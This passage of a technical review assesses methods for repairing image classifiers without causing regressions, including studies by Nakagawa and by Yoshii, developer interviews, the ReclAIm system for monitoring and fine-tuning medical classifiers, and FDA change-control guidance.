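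Nakagawa and colleagues tried 66 combinations of settings, running each ten times. For partly hidden cars, they met the looser standard but not the stricter one. For front and back views, they met both, but overall accuracy improved only slightly, and even less with drift. When they tried to prevent every regression in both the training and test data, the repair corrected very few pictures, sometimes one or none. Some settings left the weights almost unchanged.

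Nakagawa and colleagues appear to have chosen the best settings by the number of regressions on the test pictures, which makes a result of zero easier to reach by luck. Also, if a repair breaks none of 300 test pictures, the true regression rate could still be as high as about 1%. They say that preventing regressions on unknown data is inherently difficult, but they still see value in preventing them on known pictures, since a customer may require assurance that at least the known problems are solved.

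Unexpectedly, doubling the number of sampled correct pictures from 500 to 1,000 increased regressions on front and back views. The team suggests this happened because the penalty for each broken picture was halved. But a patch that breaks 1% of the correct pictures would break about twice as many in the larger sample, so the total penalty should stay about the same. Chance differences between runs could also explain the result.

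The score also gives every correction equal weight, so the search favours failures that are easy to correct or have many similar cases, even though a company may care most about a rare, difficult one.

### Critical and less critical mistakes

Yoshii, Tokumoto and Ishikawa (2022) write in *Practical Insights of Repairing Model Problems on Image Classification* that a company's pictures include critical ones, where a mistake could cause a serious accident, and less important ones. A highly accurate model may therefore be unacceptable if most of its few mistakes are on critical pictures.

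They compared NeuRecover with ordinary retraining and with retraining that penalises new errors. They used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and varied how much of the data went to the original training and how much to the update. NeuRecover improved accuracy less than the other two methods, and the gap was smaller when the original training set was four times the size of the update set than when the sizes were reversed. However, they did not label any pictures as critical or measure results on such pictures separately, so the experiment can't show which method best protects them.

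The results also show that a compatibility measure can be misleading. Yoshii and colleagues report that NeuRecover did relatively well on backward error compatibility, the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made. But it had a relatively high break rate, the share of previously correct answers that become wrong. Both can happen because a repair that leaves most old errors in place keeps compatibility high. Suppose the old model makes 1,000 errors on 10,000 pictures. A repair that corrects 100 errors and breaks 150 correct answers has a compatibility of 86%. One that corrects 500 and breaks only 100 has a compatibility of 83%, although it is better in both respects.

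Companies seem to want repairs that treat some mistakes as worse than others. *NeuRecover* reports on an informal workshop with practitioners from more than ten companies, who all agreed that such repairs matter. Their examples included missing a stop sign and mistaking another sign for "go ahead". For *Distributed Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, partners in the car industry supplied risk levels for different misclassifications. The paper's method searches for a patch for each kind of mistake, then combines the patches according to risk.

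### Why developers don't adopt repair methods

*Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 developers from different fields about testing models that keep changing. In their comparison of 16 repair methods, You and colleagues draw on these interviews to give two reasons why industry has not adopted such methods.

Developers don't trust the published results because each method was tested on different data under different conditions, sometimes on pictures that had also been used in the repair. An independent comparison suggests that they are right to be cautious.

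The other reason is that developers fear a repair will improve accuracy but reduce robustness, fairness or compatibility with the old model. Compatibility matters partly because users adapt to a model's weaknesses. For example, a doctor who has learned when to distrust a diagnostic system may not recognise the new mistakes it makes after an update.

*An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (Zohra and Johnson, 2025) reports a smaller set of interviews, with only four academic researchers, whose views may not represent those of companies. Participants said that many failures came from badly formatted input, not from the model. Fine-tuning would be a poor remedy for such failures, as it was for the reversed colour channels in the experiments with an AI agent. One participant's model was especially inaccurate on names associated with a particular ethnicity, and the participant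 repaired it by finding more data containing such names and retraining. Participants also doubted that one automatic tool could handle testing, debugging and repair as data and uses changed.

Balayn and Yang, in *Faulty or Ready?*, gave 18 computer-vision practitioners a scenario about handling failures before deployment and found that their approaches varied widely. A method that requires a clean repair set, a saved training history and a separate validation set may therefore suit only some teams.

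### ReclAIm and medical classifiers that get worse

*ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025) describes a system that monitors medical image classifiers and fine-tunes them when their performance drops. Users give it instructions in ordinary language, and AI agents based on GPT-4.1 run the necessary programs. If any of several accuracy measures falls by more than 5% from its original test value, the system can start fine-tuning automatically or wait for a person's approval.

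The fine-tuning penalizes moving weights away from their old values. It doesn't protect important weights more strongly, as elastic weight consolidation does, but it also doesn't require the original training data.

Tzanis and Klontzas tested 18 networks on five public datasets. They used 60% of each dataset to develop the networks, 20% to monitor them and 20% for fine-tuning. Eight networks triggered the alarm. After fine-tuning, the researchers tested them again on the same monitoring pictures that had triggered it:

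| Data | How monitoring pictures were chosen | Network | Original test | Monitoring, before | Monitoring, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, enlarged heart | By time | InceptionV3 | 83.2% | 74.1% | 82.8% |
| Chest X-rays, enlarged heart | By time | VGG16 | 85.7% | 82.3% | 82.9% |
| Chest CT, COVID-19 | At random | InceptionV3 | 91.5% | 60.0% | 91.7% |
| Chest CT, lung nodules | At random | DenseNet121 | 85.8% | 83.4% | 85.6% |
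| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | At random | VGG16 | 94.9% | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| Brain MRI, tumours | At random | InceptionV3 | 96.7% | 92.5% | 95.8% |
| Brain MRI, tumours | At random | ResNet50 | 95.3% | 93.6% | 96.4% |
| Brain MRI, tumours | At random | EfficientNet | 96.5% | 96.1% | 96.4% |

Only the heart dataset tests whether a network gets worse over time. In the other four, the monitoring images were a random part of the same collection, so six of the eight alarms had nothing to do with a new scanner or a change in patients. The alarm is very sensitive, because a 5% fall in any one measure sets it off. On brain scans, EfficientNet set it off when its accuracy on one tumour type fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. The reported figures imply that fine-tuning gave it one more correct answer out of about 360.

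The largest recovery, on COVID-19 scans, is hard to interpret. InceptionV3's score had fallen by more than 31 points on randomly chosen scans. Chance can't plausibly explain a fall that large, especially since the three other networks tested on the same scans changed by two points or less. InceptionV3 had started giving the same answer for almost every scan. A fault in how the system loaded the network or prepared the scans could have caused this, and an operator should look for such a fault before fine-tuning.

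On the heart X-rays, the same network was also heavily biased towards one answer. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on one class from 51.7% to 88.2% but lowered it on the other from 95.5% to 77.7%. At least 17.8% of the images in the second class therefore went from right to wrong, so the negative flip rate over both classes was at least 9%. Fine-tuning restored the network's earlier balance between the classes, but a hospital would need to know which kind of mistake had become more common. Adjusting the decision threshold might have restored much of that balance without changing any weights.

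Tzanis and Klontzas acknowledge that they didn't directly measure forgetting. They also calculated accuracy per image or scan without accounting for multiple images from the same patient. The system needs correctly labeled images for monitoring, which clinics often lack. The trial shows that agents can run the monitoring and fine-tuning, but it gives little evidence about how well the repairs would work in a clinic.

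### Rules for updating medical models

In the United States, updating a medical classifier may require a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer have certain changes reviewed in advance. The manufacturer can then make the changes covered by the plan without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

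The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers data collection, retraining, performance evaluation and release. Before making a change, the manufacturer specifies the test data, the performance measures and the results the new model must achieve. The test data has to be separate from the training data. The tests should cover both the intended improvement and any existing performance the change might affect.

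These requirements address several weaknesses of published repair experiments. A manufacturer that sets its passing score in advance can't easily pick whichever measure makes the repair look best. Testing existing performance can also reveal regressions, if the test images include enough cases from rare groups.

A plan also has to describe changes in advance, which suits predictable updates such as retraining for a new scanner. An unexpected failure may need a repair that the plan doesn't cover, and that repair could still require a new application.

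The guidance is not binding. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA as saying that such documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". The rules may also develop further. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) describes new guidance from an international forum of medical device regulators, which aims to make national software rules more similar. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that AI is also among the FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

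ReclAIm doesn't yet meet all the regulatory requirements for such updates. Tzanis and Klontzas note that it lacks version control linked to the deployed models and a formal specification of permitted changes. Without version control, a clinic that discovers a regression may struggle to identify the model responsible or restore the previous one.
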